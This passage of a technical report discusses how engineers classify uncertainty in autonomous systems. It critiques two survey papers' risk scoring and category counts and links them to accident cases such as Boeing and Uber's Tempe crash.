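Engineers can also classify uncertainty by whether anyone is aware of the gap in knowledge. An earlier version of *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (Mäkelburg et al., 2025) describes a scale from complete knowledge at level 0 to uncertainty about the levels themselves at level 4. At level 1, people know what they do not know. At level 2, they are unaware of the gap, and at level 3 they also have no process that could reveal it. Waymo's uncertainty about the size of an outage was at level 1. Boeing's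 uncertainty about the full effect of repeated commands was probably at level 2, since a realistic simulator flight could have revealed the gap. Unlike the location of the uncertainty, its level helps engineers decide whether to measure a known gap or search for unknown ones.

None of these headings shows how much an uncertainty matters. Mäkelburg and colleagues add a risk score, which multiplies an event's probability by its severity on a scale of 1 to 10 and rescales the result to a maximum of 100. A failure with a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 8 should score 4, but their worked example gives 40. The score also requires a probability, and engineers often lack a sound one for the uncertainties that worry them most.

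### What published research covers

The survey by Khan and colleagues gives a broader view than six accidents can, but it covers research papers rather than failures. They searched three databases for work published from 2015 to 2026 and found 2,960 records. Automatic filters removed most of these, mainly because they had appeared in journals or conferences outside a chosen list. The researchers then read titles, abstracts and full texts, kept 163 studies, and found 23 more by following citations.

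They sorted the uncertainty in these 186 studies into 16 categories and allowed each study to have several. The most common were:

| Category | Studies | Share of 186 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and specification | 89 | 47.8% |
| Environment | 53 | 28.5% |
| Model | 53 | 28.5% |
| Randomness | 48 | 25.8% |
| Physical dynamics | 48 | 25.8% |

The resources category was much less common, appearing in 24 studies. Researchers, like accident investigators, usually find more than one kind of uncertainty. The counts for all 16 categories add up to 595, or about 3.2 categories per study.

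Of the 53 studies on the environment, 28 also dealt with safety, specification or testing. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers study uncertain environments largely because of their effect on safety and on confidence in tests. But nearly half of all the studies dealt with safety or specification, so a large overlap would occur even if the two subjects were unrelated. Multiplying 53 by each category's share of the 186 studies gives the overlap to expect in that case:

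| Second category | Environment studies that also had it | Number expected if the categories were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and specification | 28 | 25.4 |
| Randomness | 18 | 13.7 |
| Faults and reliability | 13 | 12.5 |
| Communication and timing | 12 | 11.4 |
| Model | 12 | 15.1 |

The figure of 28 is only slightly above the expected 25.4, and the difference could easily be chance. The survey shows that researchers often discuss several uncertainties together, but it gives little evidence of a special link between the environment and safety. The overlap between the environment and the model is slightly smaller than expected, although these two headings are the hardest to separate in practice.

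The choice of journals probably affected the ranking. Khan and colleagues concentrated on software engineering, a field with a strong interest in testing and verification, and one journal supplied 72 of the 186 studies. Their main search also required a term such as "layer", so it would have missed relevant papers without one. One author coded the answers to each research question, starting with abstracts for the categories, which the whole team then reviewed. Some counts vary within the paper. Safety and specification has 89 studies in one place and 91 in another, and the environment has 53, 54 or 55. These differences are too small to change the top category.

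That category is a problem for the Fraunhofer list because it mostly concerns assurance, which no Fraunhofer heading covers directly. Burton's broad definition of the model could include a hazard analysis or a test simulation, but Uber's weak oversight of its tests would be hard to fit under it. Engineers could add assurance as a sixth location, but it seems better to treat it as a separate question, because evidence about any of the five can be weak. For each location, they would then ask what they do not know and how well they have checked what they think they know.

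The survey partly supports the idea that the kind of uncertainty narrows the choice of remedy. Khan and colleagues found that researchers tend to use simulation and scenario testing for uncertain environments, robust or adaptive control for uncertain physical dynamics, and special protective mechanisms for attacks. This shows which remedies researchers choose, but not whether they work better than others. The most common approach, used in 72 studies, was to manage resources and optimise the system's operation, which often reduces the effects of uncertainty but not the uncertainty itself.

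People receive less attention in this research than the accidents suggest they should. Only 21 of the 186 studies dealt with uncertainty about human behaviour or preferences, and Khan and colleagues consider the subject underrepresented. People played an important part in all six cases, whether as pilots, remote staff, a test operator or those who set up the agents' access and instructions.

Weyns and colleagues also find that research on self-adaptive systems has concentrated on parametric uncertainty, in which the model has the right form but some of its values are unknown, such as how often a component fails. Much less work addresses structural uncertainty, in which the model cannot represent what happens. The missing crossing goal at Tempe and the missing sequence of commands in Boeing's tests were structural, so more precise estimates of existing values would not have revealed them.
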